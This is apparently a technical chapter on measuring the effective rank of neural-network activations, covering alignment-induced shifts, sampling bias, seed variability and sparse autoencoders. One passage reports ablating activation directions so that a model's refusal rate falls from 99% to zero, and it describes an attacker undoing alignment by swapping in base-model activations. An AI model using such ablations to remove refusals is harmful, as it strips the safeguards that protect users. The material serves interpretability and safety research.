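Nakamura's difference matrices come from three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each paired with its instruction-tuned version. Llama has 4,096 units per layer and the other two have 3,584. Each row holds the change in activations at the last token of one prompt. The prompts were 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and fraud, and 200 harmless factual questions for comparison. The effective rank is the explained-variance rank at a tolerance of 5%, averaged over layers.

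Aligned models normally receive prompts inside a chat template, a set of tokens that mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Base models normally receive plain text. If each model gets its usual input, the difference between them mixes the effect of alignment training with the effect of the extra tokens. The last token also differs, because a templated prompt usually ends in the same formatting token, while a plain prompt ends in whatever word or punctuation mark ends the request.

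To separate the two effects, Nakamura built four matrices for the harmful requests. Writing $a$ for the aligned model's activations and $b$ for the base model's, they are:

- naive: $a(\text{chat}) - b(\text{plain})$
- template-matched: $a(\text{chat}) - b(\text{chat})$
- within-aligned: $a(\text{chat}) - a(\text{plain})$
- difference-in-differences: the template-matched matrix, minus the average template-matched row for the harmless questions

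Most of the results are fractions of the number of units. The table converts them to numbers of directions and adds a centred version of the template-matched matrix.

| Matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Template-matched, centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |

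Using the same template for both models lowers the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. The within-aligned matrix compares an aligned model with itself, so its differences come from formatting, not alignment training. Its effective rank is still higher than that of the naive matrix in every pair.

Nakamura attributes the drop in effective rank to the removal of formatting variance. But the effective rank of an uncentred matrix can fall because the rows vary in fewer directions or because their shared offset grows relative to the variation. Centring both the naive and the template-matched matrices would help distinguish these explanations, but Nakamura reports centred results only for the template-matched matrix.

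Averaging over layers also hides large differences. In Qwen, the template-matched rank is 5 in layer 13 and 49 in layer 24.

### The offset in the alignment shift

The last two rows of the table have far higher effective ranks than the template-matched matrix because they remove some or all of its offset. In the middle layers, the first direction of the template-matched matrix holds about 80% or more of the energy, and the effective rank at a tolerance of 20% averages 1.0 for Llama and Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, this direction is almost identical to the average difference between the two models (cosine above 0.999).

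Centring also changes what the 5% tolerance means. If the offset holds 80% of the energy, the variation between prompts holds the other 20%, and an overall tolerance of 5% can leave out a quarter of that variation. The 12 directions for Llama would then be the offset plus 11 directions that cover about 75% of the variation. After centring, the same tolerance requires covering 95% of the variation, which takes 78 directions. If the offset held 90% of the energy, the uncentred threshold would cover only half the variation.

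The difference-in-differences matrix falls between these cases. Using the same template for an aligned model and its base model still leaves a formatting effect, because only the aligned model has learned to react to the template. This effect also appears with harmless questions, so subtracting their average works like partial centring. It removes the offset common to both kinds of prompt and keeps what is specific to harmful ones. The resulting effective rank is higher than the template-matched rank in all three pairs, and higher than the naive rank in Gemma and Qwen, so removing the template effect does not always lower the effective rank.

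Nakamura uses difference-in-differences to find a direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues defined a refusal direction as the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The cosine between this direction and the first direction of the template-matched matrix is only 0.34 for Llama, 0.39 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen. With difference-in-differences, the cosines rise to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

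Part of this agreement is built into the arithmetic. Let $\bar a_h$ and $\bar a_c$ be the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and $\bar b_h$ and $\bar b_c$ the base model's. The average row of the difference-in-differences matrix is

$$(\bar a_h - \bar b_h) - (\bar a_c - \bar b_c) = (\bar a_h - \bar a_c) - (\bar b_h - \bar b_c)$$

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction. If the base model separates harmful from harmless prompts only weakly, the average row must point roughly in that direction. The high cosines show that the subtraction works as intended, but they are not independent evidence that alignment training shifts activations along the refusal direction.

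The large offset can also affect behaviour, so it isn't merely a formatting leftover. Nakamura removed leading directions of the template-matched matrix from the aligned models' activations in a band of middle layers and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. In Gemma, removing only the first direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 99%. Centring would have deleted almost exactly this first direction before the analysis. The effect was much smaller in the other models, where removing one direction lowered refusals from 97% to about 85% in Llama and from 96% to 92% in Qwen. In Llama, removing the second direction alone had no visible effect, so a direction's strength doesn't reliably predict how much it influences behaviour.

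Nakamura also tested the measure on a small network with 128 units, where the size of the change could be controlled. A safety rule added along one direction gave an effective rank of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 22, and fine-tuning with a penalty that spread the change out gave 42 to 51. But similar ranks didn't imply similar robustness. Removing the 40 strongest directions from two versions with ranks of about 51 left compliance with the rule at 100% in one and 10% in the other. The test is evidence that the formula tracks concentration, but it doesn't check the template correction because this network takes no prompts.

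The low rank seen on harmful prompts also appears for contrasts unrelated to safety training. Llama's matrix for the contrast between English and French has an effective rank of about 32 to 35, under 1% of its units. Nakamura therefore treats low rank as a general property of concepts that a model represents linearly, and as a description of the activations, not of the computation that produces them.

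### Raw and standardised ranks across layers

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures effective rank in two ways at every layer of seven video and multimodal models. The first, RankMe, is the entropy effective rank of the raw activations' singular values. The second, which the paper calls covariance effective rank, centres and standardises the activations, then applies the entropy formula to the squared singular values.

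They compared both measures with how well layers recognised actions in two video datasets and grouped videos from one of them, UCF101, which covers 101 human actions. This gave 21 combinations of model and task. Both measures tended to be higher in layers that performed better. But in Gemma 4, a recent multimodal model from Google, layers with higher effective rank by either measure did worse on both UCF101 tasks. Gemma 4's best layer for grouping these videos was layer 13 of 42, which scored 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the last layer.

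The measures differed more when Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used them to choose a layer. For each combination, they took the layer with the highest effective rank and calculated how far its score was below the best layer's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Choice of layer | Mean shortfall | Median | Largest | Better / same / worse than last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 8 / 9 / 4 |
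| Last layer | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.169 | n/a |
| Highest covariance effective rank | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.217 | 10 / 3 / 8 |

Covariance effective rank beat the last layer more often than RankMe did, but its mistakes were larger. RankMe matched the last layer's result nine times and covariance effective rank three times. If each tie means the measure picked the last layer, the two measures chose different layers in at least six of the 21 combinations.

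These results can't show whether centring or standardising made the choice worse, because the formula changes along with the preparation. The two changes can also have opposite effects on the measured rank. In the four-input table above, covariance effective rank is higher than RankMe, at 3 against 1.50. For standardised activations with the earlier example spectrum of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is lower, at 2.18 against 3.67. Separating the causes would require applying both entropy formulas to the raw, centred and standardised versions of each layer, which takes only three decompositions per layer.

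There is some reason to suspect the standardising or the squaring more than the centring. A linear classifier with a constant term can cancel a shared offset, and subtracting the mean doesn't change the distances that a clustering algorithm uses. A measure that ignores the offset therefore has no obvious disadvantage for these tasks. Standardising changes distances and gives weak units more influence than they have in the representations the tasks used.

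Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues report that RankMe, computed on raw activations, rises towards the end of several networks, including V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos. This rise could mean that the activations vary in more directions, that a shared offset has weakened, or that the units' scales have become more even. Plotting the centred effective rank and the offset's share of the energy alongside RankMe would show which of these changed.

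### Matching the preparation to the question

Uncentred activations are appropriate when the offset is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Nakamura considers an attacker who wants to undo the alignment shift by replacing a model's activations with the base model's along a few directions. The offset is most of that shift, so the uncentred rank of 12 describes the attacker's task better than the centred rank of 78. The centred matrix is better for comparing how alignment training affects different harmful requests, because the offset is the same for all of them.

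How a system later uses its activations can also determine whether to centre them. Cosine similarity, which many search systems use to compare vectors, depends on the offset. Inputs A and B in the four-input table have a cosine similarity of 0.995 before centring and −0.33 after. If the system compares uncentred vectors, it may score almost all inputs as similar even when the effective rank after centring is high.

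Standardising suits data whose variables have arbitrary scales, such as measurements from different instruments. Within one layer of a network, however, a unit with larger variance may have more influence on the next layer, and equalising the variances would then discard relevant information. Standardising is easier to justify if the next layer rescales each unit itself, because the raw variances are then less informative about influence.

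The right prompt format also depends on the comparison. Both models need the same template to isolate the effect of alignment training, although the base model then receives an unfamiliar format. The naive matrix, computed with each model's usual input, is the right one for describing how a chat assistant's activations differ from those of a base model completing plain text. Its effective rank of 46 for Llama then reflects training and formatting together.

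## How the number of inputs changes the result

If a layer's 768 units all vary independently and equally, its true participation ratio is 768, but a researcher who computes it from 100 inputs will get about 88. Even with a suitable formula and preparation, the measured value is too low because a small sample makes activations look more concentrated than they are.

Part of the shortfall comes from a mathematical limit. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which measures the participation ratio of language models' hidden states, notes that a covariance matrix estimated from $N$ inputs has a rank of at most $N - 1$. With 100 inputs, the effective rank therefore can't exceed 99. But this limit doesn't explain why the same layer's measured effective rank is only 384 with 768 inputs, or 713 with 10,000.

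### Deriving the bias

The participation ratio's denominator, the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, equals the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. Suppose there are $d$ independent units with mean 0 and variance 1. A row's dot product with itself is its squared length, about $d$, so each self-pair adds about $d^2$. The dot product of two different rows averages zero, and its square averages $d$. There are $N$ self-pairs and roughly $N^2$ pairs of different rows, so

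$$\sum_i \sigma_i^4 \approx N d^2 + N^2 d$$

The sum of the squared singular values is the sum of all squared entries, about $Nd$. The measured participation ratio is therefore

$$\frac{(Nd)^2}{N d^2 + N^2 d} = \frac{1}{1/d + 1/N}$$

Other formulas have the same problem to different degrees. The table gives approximate values for 768 independent, normally distributed units, for which every entry should be 768.

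| Inputs | Participation ratio | Entropy effective rank, squares | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 94 | 54 |
| 768 | 384 | 466 | 192 |
| 10,000 | 713 | 739 | 471 |
| 100,000 | 762 | 765 | 649 |

Stable rank does worst because it depends on the largest singular value, which chance correlations inflate the most.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general rule. They treat the matrix as $P$ inputs and $Q$ units drawn at random from a much larger matrix whose participation ratio is $\gamma$. If all three numbers are large and the rows and columns have uniform lengths, the measured value follows

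$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

on average. They compare this to electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance has the most influence. The $1/Q$ term matters when an experimenter records only some of a brain region's neurons. It drops out for an artificial layer, where every unit is available.

The number of inputs needed for an accurate measurement depends on the true dimensionality, not on the layer's width. With 1,000 inputs, a layer with a true participation ratio of 10 has a measured ratio of 9.9, whether it has 768 units or 4,096.

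Uneven row lengths make the bias worse. The general formula multiplies $P$ by the square of the rows' mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of their lengths. If a tenth of the inputs produce equally strong activations and the rest almost none, this factor is about 0.1, so 1,000 inputs give as much bias as 100 inputs with equal row lengths.

### Bias and scatter

Repeating the measurement with a different measurement seed, which selects a different random set of inputs, shows how much the result varies but not how biased it is. For the 768 independent units, the participation ratio at 100 inputs is about 88, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 between samples. Averaging a thousand samples would make that estimate very precise but bring it no closer to 768.

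Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing inputs with replacement, can bias the effective rank downward. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura drew 200 resamples of the 200 harmful prompts for each layer. The effective rank varied by only 1 or 2 across resamples, but its values were centred at or below the value for the full set. Each resample contains about 126 of the 200 distinct prompts, and repeated prompts add no new directions.

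Bootstrapping can lower the participation ratio much more when the true dimensionality is high. In a bootstrap sample of 100 inputs, the repeats create about as many extra matching pairs as there are self-pairs, so the $1/N$ term doubles. The 768 independent units would then have a participation ratio of about 47, and the spread around 47 would be a poor measure of the error in the original 88. Drawing fresh inputs, or subsampling without replacement, avoids the repeats.

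### Removing the self-pairs

With 100 inputs and 768 independent units, the 100 self-pairs add about 59 million to the denominator, while the 9,900 pairs of different inputs add only 7.6 million. In an unlimited sample the self-pairs' share would be negligible, so Chun and colleagues leave them out and average over pairs of different inputs. In the example this average is 768. Dividing the square of the mean squared row length, $768^2$, by this average gives the correct 768.

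The full estimator also handles centring, which creates further overlaps because every input contributes to the mean that is subtracted from it. Chun and colleagues expand the centred numerator and denominator into averages of products of activations and keep only the products in which all the inputs differ. Some of these products involve four inputs, so the estimator needs at least four. Looping directly over sets of four would be slow, so they rewrite the restricted sums as ordinary ones, and the computing time grows with the size of the matrix at the same rate as for the uncorrected version.

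The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is slightly biased because the denominator is noisy. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately across several samples, then dividing, reduces this bias.

Correcting the bias increases the scatter. For the independent units at 100 inputs, the corrected estimate averages about 768 but has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 0.2 for the uncorrected estimate of 88. Averaging corrected estimates over fresh samples does help, because they scatter around the true value.

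The estimator has versions that correct for the sampling of inputs, of units, or of both. The inputs-only version is appropriate when all of a layer's units are recorded. Correcting for units as well treats them as a sample from a larger population. If the layer had 768 independent units, that population would have infinitely many dimensions, so the estimate would be unstable and could be enormous.

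### Tests on synthetic data, brains and Llama 3

Chun and colleagues first generated data with a true participation ratio of 50, by making each unit a random weighted sum of 50 hidden variables plus a little noise. They varied the number of inputs with 100 units, then the number of units with 200 inputs. For 200 inputs and 100 units, their rule predicts an uncorrected value of about 29. Unlimited inputs would raise it only to 33, because there would still be only 100 units. The estimator that corrects for the limited number of both inputs and units recovered 50 over a wide range of sizes, with a very small bias when there were very few inputs or very few units.

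They then used calcium imaging, electrode and fMRI recordings of responses to natural images in mouse visual cortex, two macaque visual areas and human visual cortex. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these responses, so they subsampled each dataset 50 to 500 times and checked whether the estimates stayed constant as the sample grew. The fully corrected estimate changed least in all four datasets. Correcting only for inputs gave a value that barely depended on the number of images but still rose with the number of recorded units, and correcting only for units gave the opposite pattern. A biased estimate could also stay constant, but the synthetic results make that less likely here.

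The artificial network was Llama 3, with 4,096 units per layer. Chun and colleagues ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages through it and used the activations at each sentence's last token. Nearly all of the correction came from adjusting for the number of inputs rather than the number of units, as expected when every unit in a layer is recorded. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low in every layer, but it still broadly rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. The corrected version showed finer differences between layers.

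The formula explains both results. With 48 inputs, true values of 30 and 60 come out as about 18 and 27. Their order stays the same, but the ratio between them falls from 2 to less than 1.5.

### Noise can raise the estimate

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading and editing transformers directly, reports that sampling biases its participation ratio downward, most severely for training seeds with the highest true values. Noise spread evenly over all directions biases it upward. For example, two directions with a variance of 50 each have a participation ratio of 2, but adding a variance of 0.1 along each of 768 directions raises it to 6.2.

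The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts (the texts given to the model) into two halves and measuring how units in one half vary with units in the other. Noise that is independent between the halves then cancels on average. Chun and colleagues similarly multiply brain responses from two presentations of the same image. Their method does not remove noise that persists across presentations, such as slow drift in the recording.

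### Comparing models and layers

Measuring two identical models on different numbers of inputs can make them appear to differ. If both have 768 independent units, the participation ratio is 303 for the one measured on 500 inputs and 555 for the one measured on 2,000. Unequal sample sizes can also reverse a real difference. A layer with a true participation ratio of 300 has a measured ratio of 171 on 400 inputs, while a layer with a true ratio of 200 has a measured ratio of 192 on 5,000 inputs.

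Using 400 inputs for both layers gives effective ranks of 171 and 133, which puts the layers back in the correct order. But their ratio is 1.3 instead of the true 1.5, so using the same number of inputs makes the comparison fairer without correcting either estimate. The number of inputs can differ unintentionally, for instance when two language models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

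Nakamura used 200 harmful prompts for each of the three pairs of models, and also repeated the measurement with 50, 100 and 200 prompts at one middle layer each in Llama and Gemma. The effective rank levelled off well below the number of prompts, so Nakamura concludes that the signal determines it, not the sample. The levelling off is better evidence for this than the distance from the maximum, because a measurement can be well below the maximum and still be limited by the sample. For example, a true participation ratio of 200 measured on 200 inputs comes out at 100, half its true value.

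The test used the uncentred matrix, where a few prompts are enough to estimate the dominant offset. The result doesn't apply to the centred matrix, whose much higher effective rank is more affected by the bias.

Plotting effective rank against the number of inputs shows whether a measurement has levelled off. For the participation ratio, it helps to plot the reciprocal against $1/N$, since the formula predicts a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the reciprocal of the true value. The independent units have a measured participation ratio of 303 at 500 inputs and 434 at 1,000, and extending the line through these two points gives an estimate of 768. Chun and colleagues regard visual checks and extrapolation as makeshift, but both work on any dataset that can be subsampled. The line will bend if the formula's assumptions fail.

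*Intention Collapse* instead compares its trends with those from estimators based on the distances between neighbouring points. These estimators measure local dimensionality, which can differ from the participation ratio even with unlimited data. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have a local dimensionality of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. So agreement between the trends is reassuring, but can't confirm a particular value. TwoNN, a popular neighbour-based method, also substantially overestimated the dimensionality in Chun and colleagues' test on noisy synthetic data.

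When matrices differ in width, subsampling units to a common number shows how much of a difference in effective rank could come from width alone. This matters most in neuroscience. The mouse recordings in Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *NeuroLens*, contain between 159 and 498 units depending on the day. If the true participation ratio were 100, recordings of those two sizes would give 61 and 83, even with unlimited inputs. Lyu and colleagues' model converts each day's recording into vectors of the same length. This equalises the number of columns, but a vector computed from 159 neurons still draws on less information than one computed from 498.

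### Tokens from the same text

The correction assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the population the researcher wants to study. Chun and colleagues come closer to meeting this assumption by taking one token per sentence. Many language-model studies use every token, even though tokens from the same text are not independent.

Suppose 10,000 tokens come from 100 texts and, in the extreme case, all tokens in a text have identical activations. There are then only 100 distinct inputs, and the measured effective rank of 768 independent units falls from 713 to 88. Removing each token's pairing with itself raises the effective rank only to 89, because every token still has 99 exact copies.

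A less extreme model gives each text $m$ tokens and lets a share $r$ of the variance be common to all tokens in a text. The $N$ tokens then count as about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r^2}$$

independent inputs. With 100 tokens per text and half the variance shared, 10,000 tokens are worth about 388. The participation ratio is about 258, and the correction raises it only to about 265. Excluding every pair of tokens from the same text, instead of only the self-pairs, would remove this bias if the texts themselves are independent.

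Plotting the participation ratio against the number of tokens can hide the problem. Using only half the tokens from each of 100 texts lowers the ratio from 258 to 253, so the curve seems to have levelled off even though it has reached only a third of the true value. Doubling the number of texts to 200 raises the ratio from 258 to 386. The horizontal axis should therefore show the number of texts, and each subsample should keep or drop whole texts.

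## Retraining the same network with another seed

With enough independent inputs, a researcher can measure one trained network's effective rank precisely, but that doesn't show what the effective rank of another network trained the same way would be. The training seed determines the random initial weights and usually the order of the data, so changing it can produce a network with almost the same loss but a different spectrum. Without knowing how large these differences are, a researcher can't tell whether a gap in effective rank between two training methods comes from the methods or from chance.

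### How a seed changes the spectrum

The loss doesn't determine the spectrum, because networks with different spectra can compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated ReLU units, each with a variance of 1, so its centred activations have a participation ratio of 2. If we triple one unit's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network's output stays the same for every input. But the variances are now 9 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to 1.22.

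The starting weights influence which of these equivalent networks a training run reaches. Without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, plain gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between the summed squares of each ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Some of the imbalance in the random starting weights therefore lasts until the end of training. In a wide layer, each sum covers hundreds of weights and varies little between seeds, so this effect alone should be small.

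Differences in what the runs learn can matter more. A network with spare capacity may learn an optional feature under one seed but not another. One run may also collapse while another recovers. Gowda and Mittal found similar collapse rates across seeds, but their result doesn't rule this out.

### Why the order of the units doesn't matter

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs to put the same signal in the same unit, and a signal that occupies one unit in the first run may be spread over several in the second.

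Neither difference affects the effective rank of a representation matrix. Any matrix $H$ can be written as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the columns of $U$ are patterns over the inputs and the columns of $V$ are directions over the units. Reordering or rotating the units multiplies $H$ on the right by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which gives

$$HQ = U \Sigma V^\top Q = U \Sigma (Q^\top V)^\top$$

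Reordering the units changes only the directions over them. The singular values in $\Sigma$ stay the same, and so does any effective rank computed from them. A difference in effective rank between two seeds therefore can't come from the order of the units. The effective rank can change, however, if the researcher standardises the units after a rotation, or folds each row into a smaller matrix, where the order of the entries matters.

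The tripled unit in the earlier example is a different case. Stretching one axis isn't a rotation, so it does change the singular values.

### Testing whether two runs learned the same directions

Effective rank does not depend on which directions a network uses, so two networks can have the same effective rank but represent different things. The table shows the centred activations of three small networks on the same four inputs.

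| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | C, unit 1 | C, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All three networks have singular values of 2 and 2, so their effective rank is 2 under each threshold-free formula. Network B contains the same information as A, rotated by 45 degrees. Network C shares A's first unit, but its second unit separates inputs 1 and 4 from inputs 2 and 3, which no weighted sum of A's units can do.

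A projector can detect this difference. Let $U_A$ hold the first $k$ patterns over the inputs from network A, each scaled to length 1. The matrix $P_A = U_A U_A^\top$ keeps the part of any column that A's patterns can reproduce and removes the rest. The share of network B's energy that lies within A's directions is

$$\frac{\lVert P_A H_B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_B \rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, with $k = 2$, the share is 100% for B and 50% for C. This ratio gives B's strong directions more weight. To count all $k$ directions equally, we can use

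$$\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_A P_B) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_A^\top U_B \rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same subspace and 0 if they are at right angles.

The comparison uses patterns over inputs, so both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order. Comparing directions over units wouldn't work because separately trained networks don't have matching units in the same positions. Even two networks that differed only in the order of their units would look unrelated.

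Some overlap also arises by chance. With $N$ centred inputs, a random set of $k$ directions captures $k/(N-1)$ of the energy on average. This share is two thirds in the four-input example, so C's 50% does not indicate similarity. With 10,000 inputs and $k = 50$, chance overlap is 0.5%.

### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) uses the energy-weighted ratio to study sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Researchers use SAEs to interpret language models, so it is a problem that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

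Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. Each had a dictionary of 16,384 features and used 64 of them at a time. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine between its direction and that of some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

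They then computed the entropy effective rank of the directions in each group, using the same number of features from each because a larger set can span more directions. They report the rank as a fraction of GPT-2's 768 units, and the table also gives it as a number of directions.

| Share of other SAEs in which features reappear | Effective rank / 768 | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 ± 0.006 | 451 ± 5 |
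| At most 5% | 0.649 ± 0.006 | 498 ± 5 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 ± 0.004 | 621 ± 3 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 ± 0.004 | 617 ± 3 |

Unstable features occupy fewer directions, and largely the same ones in each SAE. The leading directions of one SAE's unstable features explained another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own leading directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 score (which combines missed features and false alarms) of about 0.73 when features counted as unstable only if they never reappeared.

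This pattern would arise if each SAE divided the same subspace along different axes. If ten orthogonal features span a ten-dimensional subspace, another SAE could span it with ten features whose cosines with the original ones all have a magnitude of about 0.32. No feature would pass the 0.7 test, although the subspaces would overlap 100%.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism can produce unstable features by building artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions and twenty shared a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly under every seed. The twenty had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, but the subspaces that the SAEs learned for them overlapped clearly more than random subspaces. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim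 that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

A random subspace of about 450 directions in a 768-dimensional space would capture 59% of another SAE's energy, so a high overlap at that size is weaker evidence than the same overlap with 50 directions.

The table is useful because few papers report effective rank with a margin across many seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't define the margin. If ±5 is the standard deviation between SAEs, the effective rank varies by only about 1%. If it is the standard error of the mean over 96 SAEs, the standard deviation is nearly ten times larger, about 45 directions. Either way, the figures describe SAEs retrained on one fixed GPT-2, so they don't measure how much GPT-2's own effective rank would change if someone retrained it.

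### Batch size and weight decay in 108 language models

Training settings can change the effective rank a lot, which makes the spread between seeds harder to judge when runs differ in both settings and seed. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models in the style of OLMo, an open language model, and measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary and turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token. It contains weights rather than activations, so measuring its effective rank requires no inputs, and sampling bias and measurement seeds do not affect the result.

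The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and 64 to 768 units per layer. Kulkarni and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 8 to 128 billion, the batch size (text sequences per weight update) from 32 to 512, and the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5. They also varied the learning rate and how far it fell during training. They measured the entropy effective rank of the singular values as a percentage of the maximum.

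Larger batches and stronger weight decay each gave a higher effective rank at every model size. Kulkarni and colleagues show the size of these effects only in plots but describe the overall range among models with similar losses. For models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum, or about 154 to 307 of 384 directions. For models with 4 million parameters and a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%, or about 6 to 51 of 64 directions.

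Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates in small batches and push the matrix's rows towards similar directions. The number of updates could also contribute. With a fixed number of tokens, a batch size of 512 allows one sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 32, so the matrix may stay closer to its random starting values, which have an effective rank near the maximum. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because the effective rank also rose in a comparison that kept it constant. In that comparison, the batch size and the number of training tokens increased together, so it can't separate their effects.

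Performance did not consistently improve with effective rank. Loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, although effective rank kept rising. The smallest models did best with weak weight decay, which lowered their effective rank, while larger models benefited from somewhat stronger decay. Lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak instead of to zero raised both effective rank and loss.

Across all the models, higher effective rank still tended to accompany lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Controlling for the training settings weakened the correlation to −0.26, and adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and token count explained only 0.3% more of the variance in loss. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effects of model size and token count, the correlation was −0.74 with a standard scaling law but −0.21 with a linear fit. Both methods leave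 the effects of batch size and weight decay in place, so the difference shows how much the apparent link depends on the statistical control.

Low effective rank was more clearly harmful when the models were compressed. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, performed well despite a very low effective rank, but their performance dropped severely when Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision.

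The results for the unembedding matrix don't carry over to activations. The effective rank of the last layer's activations barely changed with batch size. Its correlation with loss was 0.77, opposite in sign to the unembedding matrix's, and fell to −0.05 after controlling for the settings.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not describe repeating any configuration with a different seed. The direction of the batch-size effect is still convincing because it recurs at six model sizes. If batch size made no difference, the chance that the largest batch would give a higher effective rank than the smallest at all six sizes would be 1 in 64. But a difference between two individual models, or a small effect like the learning rate's, could come from the seed.

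The lack of repeats matters more in their comparison with Pythia, an older family of language models. Pythia-14M gets worse late in training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply, and earlier papers attributed this to the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and it showed neither the drop nor the decline. Another run with 8 billion tokens and a batch size of 32 reached a much lower effective rank without getting worse. One such run is enough to show that low rank doesn't always harm performance, but several seeds of each model are needed to show that the attention layers, rather than chance, explain why only Pythia-14M declined.

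The PolyPythias project (2025) already provides a suitable set of models from fifty language-model pre-training runs, including repeats of Pythia models with different seeds. Computing the effective rank of each final unembedding matrix would take one decomposition per run. Repeating this for earlier checkpoints would show whether the sharp drop occurs with every seed.

### Dividing the variation between settings and seeds

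A researcher has to vary both a setting and the seed to learn whether the setting matters more. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for 34 scores used to judge sparse autoencoders. Effective rank is not one of them, so the results don't show how reliable it is, but the design would work for it unchanged.

Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, each with three seeds, and scored every run at nine checkpoints. This gives 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 values per score. If $x_{v,s,t}$ is the value for variant $v$, seed $s$ and checkpoint $t$, the variance has three parts:

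$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t})\big)$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

Each part's share is that part divided by the sum of all the parts. The table shows four of the scores. Reconstruction error measures how closely an SAE reproduces the activations. The two probing scores test whether a few features can identify a concept. The RAVEL disentangle score tests whether editing features changes one fact without changing others.

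| Score | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

For the last score, the seed accounts for 14 times as much variance as the variant. Each of the three seeds put a different one of the four variants first, so if someone had trained each variant once, their choice of the best one would have been more or less random.

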